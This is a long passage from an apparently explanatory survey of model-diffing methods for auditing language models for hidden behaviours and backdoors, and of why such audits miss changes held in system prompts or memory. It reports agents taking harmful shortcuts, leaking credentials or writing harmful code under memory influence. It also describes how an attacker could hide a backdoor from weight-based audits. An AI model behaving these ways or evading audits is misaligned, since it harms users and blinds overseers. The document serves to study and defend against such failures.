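| How the model learned the behaviour | Success rate with SVD rank truncation |
| --- | --- |
| Documents | 85–98% |
| Transcripts | 18–38% |

This is a strong result on the document-trained models, given only 15 answers and no follow-up questions. On the other models, it is no better than ordinary chat, which the authors estimate succeeds about 40 percent of the time.

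The paper suggests that truncation depends on the model confessing. At best, truncation undoes the training against confessing, and models that learned from transcripts rarely confessed even before that training. They may be unable to describe a behaviour they have only practised, whereas a model that has read 40,000 documents about its own behaviour can describe it. Adapters trained on transcripts also have higher stable ranks, so a single part holds less of the change. Truncation did badly, too, on behaviours that appear only in special situations, such as inserting hidden messages when the model believes it is writing training data.

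*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* includes a brief trial on the model with 52 beliefs about reward models. With one part per matrix, GPT-5 identified none of the beliefs. With two or three parts, it identified three beliefs, but it suspected that reward models were the common theme only when given three parts. An auditor doesn't know how many behaviours an update added, so can't know how many parts to keep. The method has also been tested only on adapters, and full fine-tuning can spread a change over many more directions.

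*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* presents the same method along with adversarial decoding, which works on logits (next-token scores) instead of weights. Like Goodfire's amplification, adversarial decoding exaggerates the difference between the fine-tuned model's logits and a reference model's.

Suppose a revealing word has probability 0.001 in the fine-tuned model and 0.00001 in the reference, while an ordinary word has probability 0.5 in both. Many systems sample only from the most likely tokens, so they would never produce the revealing word. With α = 1, Goodfire's formula multiplies each word's probability in the fine-tuned model by the ratio of that probability to the one in the reference. The revealing word gets a weight of 0.1 and the ordinary word stays at 0.5, so the revealing word goes from 500 times less likely than the ordinary word to five times less likely.

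The paper reports that adversarial decoding performs as well as SVD rank truncation on AuditBench. It also works without the earlier model if the auditor uses a model given a safety prompt as the reference. If that reference is the suspect model itself, the two sides have the same weights and differ only in their context. *Diff Mining* notes that amplification in general may have to be so strong to bring out a very low-ranked word that the text stops making sense.

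### Comparing the methods

| Method | Access needed | Change tested | Best blind result | Main doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation Difference Lens | Activations of both models | 33 narrow fine-tunes | Broad objective found for 91% | Mixing in ordinary text removes most of the signal |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Activations of both models | Ten narrow fine-tunes | About level with the lens on three of four kinds | The test models are just as narrow |
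| Diff Mining | Logits of both models | False facts, diluted with ordinary text | Higher agent scores than the lens at every dilution | Few kinds of change tested blind |
| SVD rank truncation | Weights of both models | AuditBench | 85–98% after documents, 18–38% after transcripts | Needs one dominant change and a model that can describe it |
| Adversarial decoding | Logits of the model and a reference | AuditBench | On a par with SVD rank truncation | Strong amplification can make text incoherent |
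| Agent that compares answers | Queries to both models | Hidden instructions, a trained assumption about gender | Beats an agent with one model when the change is subtle | Missed the trained assumption |
| Scaffolded text completion (no diff) | Raw-text queries to one model | AuditBench | 58% | Little gain on transcript-trained models |

The result for agents that compare answers comes from Google DeepMind. Adapter detectors are not in the table because they only label an adapter as suspicious and don't describe what it does. Their scores can also fall on new material. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.66 in four settings when a detector based on the singular vectors from *Watch the Weights* was applied to models with harmful fine-tuning.

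The percentages in the table can't be used to rank the methods. The lens counts as successful if it names a topic, while AuditBench requires the behaviour itself but allows ten guesses. The two AuditBench figures aren't directly comparable either, because SVD rank truncation used GPT-5 as the investigator and scaffolded text completion used Claude Haiku 4.5. The example adapter in the SVD post also comes from the smaller Qwen 3 14B version of the benchmark, not the Llama version.

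No blind test appears to have tried crosscoders, difference SAEs, the lens, weight methods and comparisons of answers on the same models with the same investigator. There seems to be no blind test at all of difference SAEs or of dictionaries trained further on the new model. Nor has anyone published a blind test on a real commercial update, where nobody knows the correct answer.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) comes closest to a broad comparison of these methods. It runs weight methods, the lens and Diff Mining on the same backdoored models and measures how high each one ranks the words that belong to the backdoor. The results show how an attacker could defeat one method and not another, but this isn't a blind audit because the researchers already know those words.

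In one variant, the researchers reordered and rescaled the model's hidden units, which made the weight difference large and meaningless but left the backdoor unchanged. In another, they trained only the matrices that read from the model's running activation, not the ones that write to it. The weight methods, which examine the writing matrices, no longer found the backdoor in either variant. The lens and Diff Mining ranked the backdoor's words as high as before. An auditor who expects an adversary therefore has a reason to combine weights with activations or logits, even without a ranking of the methods.

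### Diffing before a release

Anthropic has reported model diffing in the system cards that accompany its releases. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section headed "White-box model diffing". Anthropic had earlier used logit amplification, an output-based method. *Diff Mining* cites a section on it in the September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A developer can use model diffing in a pre-release assessment without basing the release decision on the result. It isn't clear that a diff has ever delayed or blocked a model's release at Anthropic or any other developer.

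## Why do these methods miss a change held only in context or memory?

A developer can compare a new model with the old one, find nothing worrying, release it, and a week later see it behave differently even though its weights haven't changed. Someone may have edited the system prompt, or the system may have stored new memories about its users. Either would change only the context, c.

### Grok's system prompt in May 2025

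A version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers questions on the social network X. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, it kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that it did so even when the question was unrelated. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for the statistics of the Orioles shortstop Gunnar Henderson.

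xAI published an explanation the next day. At about 3:15 that Wednesday morning, Pacific time, someone had changed the bot's prompt on X without authorisation. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies and values. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the change had bypassed xAI's review process for prompt edits. xAI reversed it and promised further checks on employees who edit the prompt. It also said it would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where, as IT-Online reports, the public could comment on every change. xAI didn't say what had happened to the people responsible. The Decoder (2025) notes that it had blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February as well.

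This is xAI's own account, but it fits how the behaviour came and went within hours. If it's right, an auditor comparing the model files from 13 and 14 May would have found them identical, and would also have found no change when testing the model without the bot's prompt. But anyone who asked the bot on X about baseball could have seen the change.

Grok had a second public failure in July 2025, when it posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed an update to code that runs before the model, which it said was "independent of the underlying language model" (quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). xAI found the cause by varying the context, rather than the weights as a model diff does. According to its description, reproduced in Willison (2025), it experimented with removing instructions from the prompt and traced the behaviour to three passages. One told the bot not to be afraid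 of offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

### Conversations that change a model's answers

In the Grok case, a person edited the instructions. Text that builds up during ordinary use can also shift a model's answers. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model a question, had it take part in a discussion or read some documents, and then asked the question again, all without changing the model's weights.

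The discussions covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety-related requests that one model in a pair had accepted and the other had refused. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7 percent of cases, and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9 percent. GPT-5 changed its position in 72.7 percent of cases when the other model deliberately tried to persuade it by supplying information. In the reading experiment, the models answered 51 political survey questions before and after reading political texts of up to 80,000 words. Grok 4 changed its answers to 27.2 percent of the questions.

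Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied a position, such as booking a vegan restaurant. The models' choices shifted too, though not always as much as their stated views. After the debates, GPT-5 changed its choice in 40.6 percent of cases.

Some of these changes may be noise, since the percentages include any answers that would have differed if the researchers had just asked twice. The noise in the stated political views was probably small, because GPT-5 changed only 1.7 percent of them after researching the topics itself. Answers to the safety requests may be noisier, because the researchers chose cases on which models disagree, but noise alone is unlikely to explain a figure of 54.7 percent.

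### Memories that change what an agent does

Memory carries a conversation's effects into later sessions. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting*, a 2026 perspective article, warns that memory can become "silently authoritative", meaning that a system may store something from a passing exchange and later reuse it as if it were established knowledge.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested this on a coding agent based on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through a standard set of software problems three times and wrote down strategies from its attempts. The researchers then put these strategies into its context and asked it to write harmful code. Before it had any memory, it refused 99.4 percent of such requests. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4 percent, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful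 code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. (In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded.)

When the researchers added an instruction to treat the memories only as a reference, the refusal rate rose to 66.9 percent. The same weights produced three very different refusal rates in three contexts. But the experiment compared an agent with memories to one without, so it doesn't show whether the strategies themselves weakened the refusals or whether any long text about coding would have done the same.

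In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories of past actions and the feedback they received, in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each history, a shortcut had earned good feedback but would be wrong for the next request. Models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful shortcut in more than 60 percent of cases. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Without the histories, none of the seven models tested gave an unsafe answer.

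The change can also be sudden. The researchers simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent the same ten test requests after every tenth round. Its answers stayed about equally safe until round 60, when they became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to associate refunds with good ratings. The timing means little because this is a single simulation with few test requests, but it shows how an agent can pass a test at round 50 and fail the same test ten rounds later.

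In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) added a control that the coding experiment lacked by comparing the effect of biased memories with that of equally long and detailed memories without bias. In one of their 105 scenarios, the task is to merge a large product catalogue, and the biased memories include the user's habit of skimming novels. The merging tool has a setting for how thoroughly to check the data. A model affected by the memories picks "quick" where the task calls for "comprehensive".

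For each scenario, the researchers measured the share of important settings for which the model chose a worse value with memories than without them. Across eight models, this share averaged 5 to 12 percent with neutral memories and 38 to 83 percent with biased ones, so the content of the memories mattered far more than their presence.

These are worst cases, because the researchers revised each scenario up to four times to get the largest effect on GPT-5.2. Part of the effect may also have come from wording that the memories shared with the tool's settings. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove this overlap, 85 percent of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41 percent for GPT-5.4. The results show that models are susceptible, but not how often this happens to real users.

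### What each method computes when the weights are the same

If an auditor applies the methods from the earlier sections to a system whose context has changed but whose weights haven't, the "old" and "new" models are two copies of the same file.

| Method | What it computes | Result for two identical copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight analysis | ΔW = W_new − W_old | Zero in every entry |
| Crosscoder | A shared dictionary for pairs of activations | Both activations in every pair are equal |
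| Difference SAE | A dictionary for h_new − h_old | The input is zero for every text |
| Fixed dictionary | The change in each latent's average activation | Zero for every latent |
| Activation Difference Lens | The average difference δ over many texts | The zero vector |
| Diff Mining | The change in each token's logit | Zero for every token |
| Logit amplification | ℓ_after + α(ℓ_after − ℓ_before) | The ordinary logits |
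| Regression suite | Grades for sampled answers | Two samples from the same distribution |

If ΔW is zero, its Frobenius norm and all its singular values are zero, so there is no top direction to interpret or monitor. SVD rank truncation, which adds the largest part of the change back to the old weights, returns the old model. Methods that train a model to describe a weight change have no change to describe.

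When the two copies process the same text, h_old(x) and h_new(x) are equal for every x, apart from tiny rounding differences if they run on different hardware. A crosscoder still learns a dictionary by reconstructing these shared activations, but any latent that appeared to belong to only one copy would be an artefact. Kassem and colleagues ran a control experiment with two identical copies and correctly found no such latents. If an auditor investigating a changed system prompt got the same result, it would be accurate about the weights but would not explain the change in behaviour.

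If a regression suite runs in fresh sessions without the new prompt or memory, neither can affect its results. The suite may still report a difference because the model's answers are sampled randomly, but that difference is a false alarm.

### What a fresh session leaves out

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) show how much a test suite can miss when the assistant's memory is empty. They simulated office assistants for a medical practice and a university registrar, each with about 4,000 past interactions. After every 200 interactions, they froze the memory so the test couldn't add to it, then gave the assistant the same 40 requests. They also ran each request without memory. They counted a failure as memory-induced only if the answer was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and the unsafe content matched something the assistant had retrieved.

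The assistants failed more often as their memories grew, even though none of the past interactions was an attack. Typically, an answer to one person included information about another. The memory-induced failure rate reached roughly 30 to 50 percent with memory designs that search widely through past interactions, but mostly stayed between 10 and 20 percent with a design that favours recent ones. The rates still generally rose with memory size when the researchers shuffled the interactions, so the amount of stored content seems to matter more than its order.

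The high rates come from requests that the researchers chose because at least one memory design failed on them in a pilot. Failure rates on randomly chosen requests also rose, but they were lower. The measure counts only the failures that memory causes, not those it prevents, so it can't show whether memory made the assistants less safe overall.

The same thing happened in agents that work on a user's computer and keep their memory in text files. The researchers gave such agents 20 routine programming tasks and filled their memories with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated notes. In all seven combinations of model and software, the agents exposed passwords or other credentials more often as the notes grew longer, and no agent pointed out the problem.

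Recording failures over time isn't enough to detect this. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also ran an email assistant on one mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. As the collapse approached, the emails became more numerous and more sensitive, and failures accumulated whether or not the assistant had memory. Repeating the same requests removes this problem, but a test suite that always starts with an empty memory will still miss harm caused by memory, because an empty memory can't cause any.

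### Is the blindness built in?

A model diff and a context-only change involve different comparisons:

- A model diff compares f(θ₁, c) with f(θ₂, c).
- A context-only change is a difference between f(θ, c₁) and f(θ, c₂).

The methods above all miss context-only changes because they vary the weights and hold the context fixed. They also usually take that context from a probe set, such as web pages or short chat prompts, that doesn't include the system prompt and memories of the product in use.

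To detect a change in a product's prompt, an auditor has to give one copy of the model the old prompt and the other the new one. Adding the new prompt to the probe set isn't enough, because both copies then receive it. If an auditor had given the altered Grok prompt to two identical copies and asked both about baseball, both would have brought up South Africa, and the diff would have been zero. Without that prompt, both would have talked about baseball, and the diff would again have been zero.

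Weight analysis cannot detect a change held only in context or memory, because ΔW depends only on the two model files and stays zero when their weights are identical, whatever text the model is given. Methods that compare activations or outputs do take text as an input, and they miss such a change because of how auditors usually run them. The subtraction h_new − h_old doesn't require the two activations to come from different weights, so an auditor could also use it to compare one model's activations in two contexts.

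Dabas and colleagues provide evidence that activations do register such a change. They looked at Llama 3.3 70B at the exact point where it was about to choose a setting for a tool. First they ran the model with a system prompt that told it to be, for example, impatient, and again with one that told it to be the opposite. The difference between the average activations gave them a direction v for impatience. They then removed these instructions and measured how far the user's memories alone moved the activation along v:

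π = (h_memory − h_none) · v / ‖v‖

For example, if the memories shift the activation by (3, 4) and v is (0, 2), then π is 4. The weights were the same throughout, but the average π was higher with biased memories than with neutral ones for all five biases tested.

The shift also seems to be part of the cause. When the researchers steered the model in the opposite direction at that point, it returned to the correct setting in 49 of the 66 cases where biased memories had changed it. Their method resembles the Activation Difference Lens, but compares two contexts instead of two models. The researchers had an easier task than an auditor would, because they knew which setting to examine and which bias to look for. They also studied the internals of only one model.

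Comparing outputs can also detect a change in context. Google DeepMind's agent found hidden system-prompt instructions this way, but it would have found nothing if it had queried two copies of the model without those instructions.

A backdoor isn't a context-only change, because its trigger affects only the fine-tuned model. An instruction like the one in Grok's prompt would affect both models in the same way.

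### Why auditors leave the context out

One practical reason auditors test a model without its deployed context is that outsiders often can't see that context. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed no system prompts for their most advanced systems. Meta and DeepSeek published their models' weights but not the prompts that their own services used. An auditor could run a weight diff on one of these open models and still not know what system prompt the company's chatbot receives.

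Even a published prompt may be out of date. After the May incident, xAI promised to update its public prompts regularly. On its GitHub page, several other projects were updated in August 2026, but the Grok prompts were last updated on 18 November 2025. Either the prompts in use haven't changed since then or the public copies are out of date, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

Memory is harder still, because it differs from user to user. A model has one set of weights to compare, but a product with a million users may have a million different memories, most of them private. *DriftGuard*, a 2026 paper on detecting harmful memories, says that the safety filters that check prompts and responses also largely miss failures that come from an agent's stored memory.

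### Does context act like a weight update?

One mathematical objection to separating weights from context so sharply is that the effect of context on a layer is equivalent to a change in that layer's weights. If so, a new system prompt also has a ΔW, and perhaps a weight diff could find it.

Take one weight matrix W, and let a be the activation that enters it at some token when the context is absent. Adding context shifts this activation by some vector δ, so the matrix now produces W(a + δ). We want a change ΔW that gives the same result from the original activation:

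(W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ)

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves ΔW a = Wδ. One solution is

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a gives Wδ, as required, because aᵀa = ‖a‖². The formula works whenever a isn't zero. ΔW is a column times a row, so it has rank one, like the smallest possible LoRA adapter.

For example, let W be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and let a = (1, 0) and δ = (0, 1). Then Wδ = (0, 1) and ‖a‖² = 1, so ΔW has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), and W + ΔW has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). W + ΔW turns a into (1, 1), which is what W produces from a + δ.

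Other matrices would also work. A ΔW with the rows (0, 5) and (1, 7) has the same effect on (1, 0), because its second column is multiplied by zero. The formula gives the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, which doesn't change how W acts on vectors perpendicular to a.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove this result in *Learning without training* for a transformer block, the unit from which most language models are built. In such a block, an attention layer draws on the context and passes its output to a small neural network. W is that network's first weight matrix, the activation a is the attention output at a given token without the context, and δ is the change the context makes to a. The theorem assumes that a isn't zero. Its simplest version covers a single block without skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A more general version covers a stack of blocks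 with skip connections, where the context is equivalent to a rank-one change in the matrix plus a constant vector added to the block's output.

According to the theorem, the two calculations should agree exactly. Dherin and colleagues tested this with a ten-layer transformer trained to solve linear regression problems from examples in its context. They removed the examples and changed the weights according to the formula. The new outputs agreed with the originals to about one part in a million.

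The paper also compares these implicit updates with actual fine-tuning on the same examples. The two reduced the error at a similar rate and changed the weights in similar directions. This makes the objection more serious, because it suggests that putting examples in a prompt and training on them can have much the same effect on a model. However, the evidence comes from regression problems. The paper also proves that the implicit updates take the form of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, but acknowledges that any sequence of additive updates can take that form.

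### Why this doesn't rescue the weight diff

The equivalence holds, but ΔW in the formula depends on a, which differs from token to token. Suppose a second token in the example has the activation (0, 1), and the context also shifts it by (0, 1). The correct output is (0, 2), but the matrix we calculated for the first token gives (0, 1), the same output as without the context. The second token needs its own ΔW, with the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1).

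A single ΔW with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1) works for both tokens. But if a third token has the activation (1, 1) and the context doesn't affect it, this matrix wrongly adds (0, 2) to its output. The least-squares fit to all three tokens has the rows (0, 0) and (1/3, 1/3). It adds 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3 to the second number in the three outputs, but the correct amounts are 1, 1 and 0.

Dherin and colleagues use the same kind of compromise to replace a context with one fixed weight change, called a "thought patch". They fit it to as many as 100 inputs and test it on 100 others. The more inputs they fit it to, the more closely the patched model matches the original model with its context. They tested this on a single-layer transformer that solves regression problems, far simpler than a chatbot with a long system prompt. They say a single fixed update generally can't represent a context exactly.

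The model never applies these updates to its weights. It computes W(a + δ) with its original weight matrix W, and the updated matrix appears only in a mathematically equivalent calculation. The effect disappears when the context is removed. Because no file contains the updated matrix, an auditor who subtracts one model file from the other will still get zero.

An auditor could calculate the implicit update, but that requires δ, the difference between the activation with and without the context. To get δ, the auditor has to know the context and run the model both ways, which is already a comparison of two contexts. Expressing the result as a weight change may help explain how the context works, but it doesn't help an auditor discover that the context has changed.

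### Memory stored in weights, and changes outside the model

A weight diff can detect memories that a system stores as weights. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) proposes an agent that turns useful experience into LoRA updates while it works, so that it doesn't have to keep putting the same text back into its prompt. Its ΔW is an actual matrix that the agent uses for later tokens. To detect it, the auditor would need the agent's current adapter, because the model file from the day of release doesn't change as the agent learns.

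An auditor therefore has to find out how a product stores its "memory" before choosing a method. A weight diff can't detect a change in memory that is stored as text and put back into the context. It is a natural place to start if the memory is an adapter, though inferring behaviour from the weights is still difficult.

Some changes are in neither the weights nor the memory. Shao and colleagues had software improve a coding agent's workflow, the sequence of steps in which it calls the model and combines the answers. The software replaced a single call to the model with three calls and a step that combined their answers. The new workflow looked harmless, but the share of harmful requests that the agent refused fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The researchers found that the combining step tended to select the most detailed answer, which was sometimes also the most dangerous. The agent used the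 same model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, before and after, so a diff of its weights would have been zero.

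## What comparison would reveal a change in context or memory?

If the weights haven't changed, the most direct check is to compare the old context with the new one. This is often easier than comparing weights, because most context is text that a person can read. But it only works if somebody kept the old context.

### Keeping versions of the context

Developers can keep system prompts in the version-control software programmers use for code, which records who changed which line and when. They can do the same with tool descriptions, which describe to a model what each tool does and which settings it accepts. If xAI's account of the May 2025 incident is right, a diff of Grok's prompt from before and after that night would have shown the added instruction at once.

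Memory changes during ordinary use, so the developer needs dated snapshots of it. A diff of two snapshots lists the entries that the system added, edited or deleted in between.

A retrieval index is the searchable store from which a system picks documents to put into the context. Many indexes represent each passage as a vector that a separate embedding model computes from the passage's meaning. If the developer switches to another embedding model, the same question can bring up different passages even if the documents haven't changed. A useful record of the index therefore includes the embedding model and the search settings as well as the documents.

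The most reliable record is the finished context, exactly as the application sent it to the model. Comparing stored files one by one can miss a fault in the code that combines them, and xAI blamed Grok's July 2025 failure on code that runs before the model. Full logs contain users' private data, but for the parts that all users share, a developer can store a hash instead. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the text changes, so an auditor can compare two hashes to learn that the text changed, but not how.

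A text diff doesn't show how the new text affects behaviour, and the length of the diff is a poor guide to the size of the effect. One added sentence made Claude Fable 5.2 far more likely to merge duplicated code, whereas Anthropic cut most of Claude Code's system prompt with no measurable loss. The same text can also affect two models differently, so the auditor has to test it with the weights it will be used with.

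### Two sets of weights in two contexts

Suppose a developer updates the model behind an assistant that has a memory. The auditor sends the same requests to the old and the new weights, with an empty context and with the stored memory. These failure rates are invented:

| | Empty context | Stored memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old weights | 1% | 2% |
| New weights | 1% | 12% |

A regression suite that runs in fresh sessions compares only the two figures in the left column, so it shows no change. An auditor who tests only the new weights, with and without the memory, finds that the memory adds 11 points. The auditor may then blame the memory, although it adds only 1 point with the old weights. If the auditor tests both models only with the memory, the update seems to add 10 points, although it adds none in an empty context.

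The full table shows that the failures come mostly from the combination. Statisticians call this an interaction, and its size is the effect of the update with the memory minus its effect without:

(12 − 2) − (1 − 1) = 10 percentage points

So there is no single answer to how much of the problem is due to the weights. The developer could fix most of it by either restoring the old weights or removing the memory. With 1,000 independent requests in each cell, the standard error of the interaction is about 1.2 points, so an interaction of 10 points is very unlikely to be noise.

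Smaller interactions are harder to interpret. If the memory raised the failure rate from 1 to 2 percent with the old weights and from 5 to 10 percent with the new ones, the interaction would be 4 points, yet the memory would double the failure rate of both models. It would then be more dangerous with the new weights when measured by additional failures, but not when measured by ratios. In the table above, both measures agree.

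A long context can change a model's answers whatever it contains, so an empty context isn't always the right baseline. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares real histories with meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure. An auditor can add filler as a third column. If failures rise with filler too, the length of the memory is probably part of the cause.

The test also needs the old weights, which an outside auditor can't use if the company has withdrawn them. The stored memory came from the old model, but after the update the new model will write its own entries, which may affect it differently. The table covers only the day of the update, so the auditor should repeat the tests in the right-hand column once the new model has been writing memories for a while.

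### Comparing activations in two contexts

Failure rates show a shift only if it is large enough to change some of the answers. Activations can register smaller ones. To compare two contexts, the auditor keeps the weights θ fixed and computes

δ = (1/N) Σ [h(θ, c₂, x_i) − h(θ, c₁, x_i)]

where x_i is a request and h is the activation at its last token, which is the same token in both runs. This is the Activation Difference Lens with two contexts in place of two models.

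Here δ will almost never be zero. After a model reads about cooking, for example, its activations partly reflect that topic, which is usually harmless. The auditor therefore needs a direction with a known meaning, to measure how far the context moves the activations along it.

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions of this kind. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait, such as a tendency to flatter. Software averages the activations from answers that show the trait and subtracts the average from answers that don't, which gives a vector v. An auditor can then project activations onto v, as Dabas and colleagues did with their direction for impatience, and average the results over many requests to measure how strongly the trait is present.

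The same vector can track changes in the weights. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues cite Chen's work as showing that post-training can push a model along such directions, often in unexpected ways. An auditor can therefore fill in the two-by-two table with projections instead of failure rates. Suppose the average projection is 1 for the old weights with an empty context. If adding the memory raises it to 3, and switching to the new weights instead also raises it to 3, the memory and the update have moved the model equally far towards the trait. This assumes that v represents the same trait in both models, which the auditor can check by steering each model with v.

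A persona vector covers only one chosen trait. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for a more general direction. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They then took each model's average activation when it answered as itself and subtracted its average activation over the roles. The result, which they call the Assistant Axis, measures how close a model is to its usual persona.

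Other models played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation, to test how conversations move a model along the axis. All three models stayed near their usual position during coding and writing tasks, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message, which predicted between 53 and 77 percent of the variation, although the earlier conversation also shapes what a user says next.

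Distance from the usual persona is only a rough warning of harm. The researchers asked each model to play a role and answer a harmless question, then made a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the model complied. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for about 15 to 27 percent of the variation in compliance. Models playing a demon complied more often than models playing an angel, although the two roles are about equally far from the assistant. A monitor based on the axis could flag a conversation for closer inspection, but it couldn't show on its own that anything had gone wrong.

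### Monitoring agents over long sessions

Fifteen turns is short for a coding agent session. Ding and colleagues collected 57 real sessions from users of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, with up to 2,484 user turns each. At chosen points they copied the context, asked an unrelated question on the copy and discarded the copy, so that the question couldn't influence the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after filler text. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like an assistant), and they measured drift as the score after filler minus the score after the real history.

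One question was about the model's favourite programming language. After filler, a model typically said it had no preferences, but after a long coding session the same model might name Python and explain why.

The researchers tested 23 models using one session of 9,643 agent steps, and 17 drifted by at least 0.3 points. The drift usually appeared early and didn't grow steadily afterwards. Agents periodically compact their context, replacing a long history with a shorter version. These compactions did little to reset the model, changing the drift by only 0.03 points on average over 169 events.

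The size of the effect depends on the judge. The main judge's scores showed Claude Sonnet 5 drifting by 0.165 points across all 57 sessions, but scores from five judge models differed even on the direction of the drift, and their combined estimate was about 1 percent of the scale. The judges' rankings of which models drift more were more consistent. In a later test, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

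A preference for Python is also not a safety problem. When the agents continued the same task, the real history made their next tool call more accurate, probably because it contained the file paths and error messages they needed. In ordinary chat, though, the same history led some models to ignore a simple formatting instruction or write far longer answers.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues found little drift in coding conversations, which seems to conflict with these results. But they measured activations while the model answered coding questions, and the latest message largely determined the result. Ding and colleagues changed the subject before testing the model. A model can behave normally on its task and still answer an unrelated question differently, so an auditor should test it on both.

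An auditor without access to activations can compare the answers themselves. *SPASM* (2026) asks a simulated person the same questions before a conversation and at intervals during it. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, and the drift at turn t is the cosine distance between the answer r_t and the original answer r₀:

Drift_t = 1 − cos(emb(r_t), emb(r₀))

This works with any chatbot that an auditor can query. Two answers to the same question will rarely match exactly, so the auditor should also ask each question several times at the start and subtract the distance that chance alone produces. The measure shows that the answers have changed in meaning, but somebody still has to read them to judge whether the change matters.

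Drift doesn't always require a long session. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and others in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

### Too many memories to test

Because every user's memory is different, an auditor can test only a sample. Suppose the auditor picks 300 users at random and finds no memory that causes failures. At 95 percent confidence, up to 1 percent of all users could still have a memory that does, which is 10,000 people in a product with a million users. The limit would be higher if a single test could miss a bad memory.

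Replaying long histories also takes a lot of compute. If one user's history is 100,000 tokens long, running 1,000 test requests means processing 100 million tokens for each set of weights. Software can make this much faster by processing the shared history once and reusing the intermediate results for every request. Those results depend on the weights, so the auditor has to compute them separately for the old and new models.

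Most of the stored data is private. Ding and colleagues relied on 29 donors who gave written consent, and removed identifying details before releasing the sessions. They warn that the donors came disproportionately from one professional network. A company could instead run the tests inside its own systems and give the auditor only the four failure rates, but then the auditor has to trust the company's choice of users and requests.

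Invented or borrowed memories avoid the privacy problem and may be good enough for detecting some kinds of drift. Ding and colleagues found that shuffled sessions, and sessions from unrelated work, shifted the models about as much as the original history did. Such substitutes are less suitable when the content of the memory causes the harm, as with the biased memories that Dabas and colleagues tested. For example, a test using memories that contain no patient details can't show whether an assistant would leak one patient's details to another.

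Memory also keeps changing after the test, and the effect can be sudden, as in the customer-service simulation by Shao and colleagues. Test results should therefore include the date of the memory snapshot, and the developer should regularly rerun a fixed set of requests on copies of live memories. It also makes sense to do this whenever the software that writes or retrieves memories changes, since that can alter every user's context at once.

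### When context turns into weights

Some techniques move information from the context into the weights, so the auditor must determine where a change is stored before choosing a comparison.

In context distillation, a developer trains a model to behave without a prompt as it previously behaved with one. If c is the prompt and x a request, training looks for new weights θ′ that minimise the average KL divergence between

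p(· | θ, c, x) and p(· | θ′, x)

The developer can then delete the prompt. A text diff shows only that the instructions are gone, which wrongly suggests that the model no longer follows them. An ordinary model diff works here, because comparing θ with θ′, both *without* the prompt, shows what the training moved into the weights. To check that nothing else changed, the auditor should also compare θ run with the prompt against θ′ run without it. Some difference is likely, because a single weight change generally can't reproduce a prompt's effect on every input.

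A separate network, called a hypernetwork, can read a document and produce the matrices A and B of a LoRA adapter directly, without ordinary training. The main model can then use the adapter to answer questions about the document without having it in the context. The auditor can analyse ΔW = BA or compare the model's answers with and without the adapter. Comparing the adapted model with the original model reading the document is also useful, because the adapter may have lost or distorted some of the content. The developer should keep versions of the document, the adapter and the hypernetwork. If the hypernetwork changes, the same document will produce a different adapter, and a diff of the documents won't reveal this.

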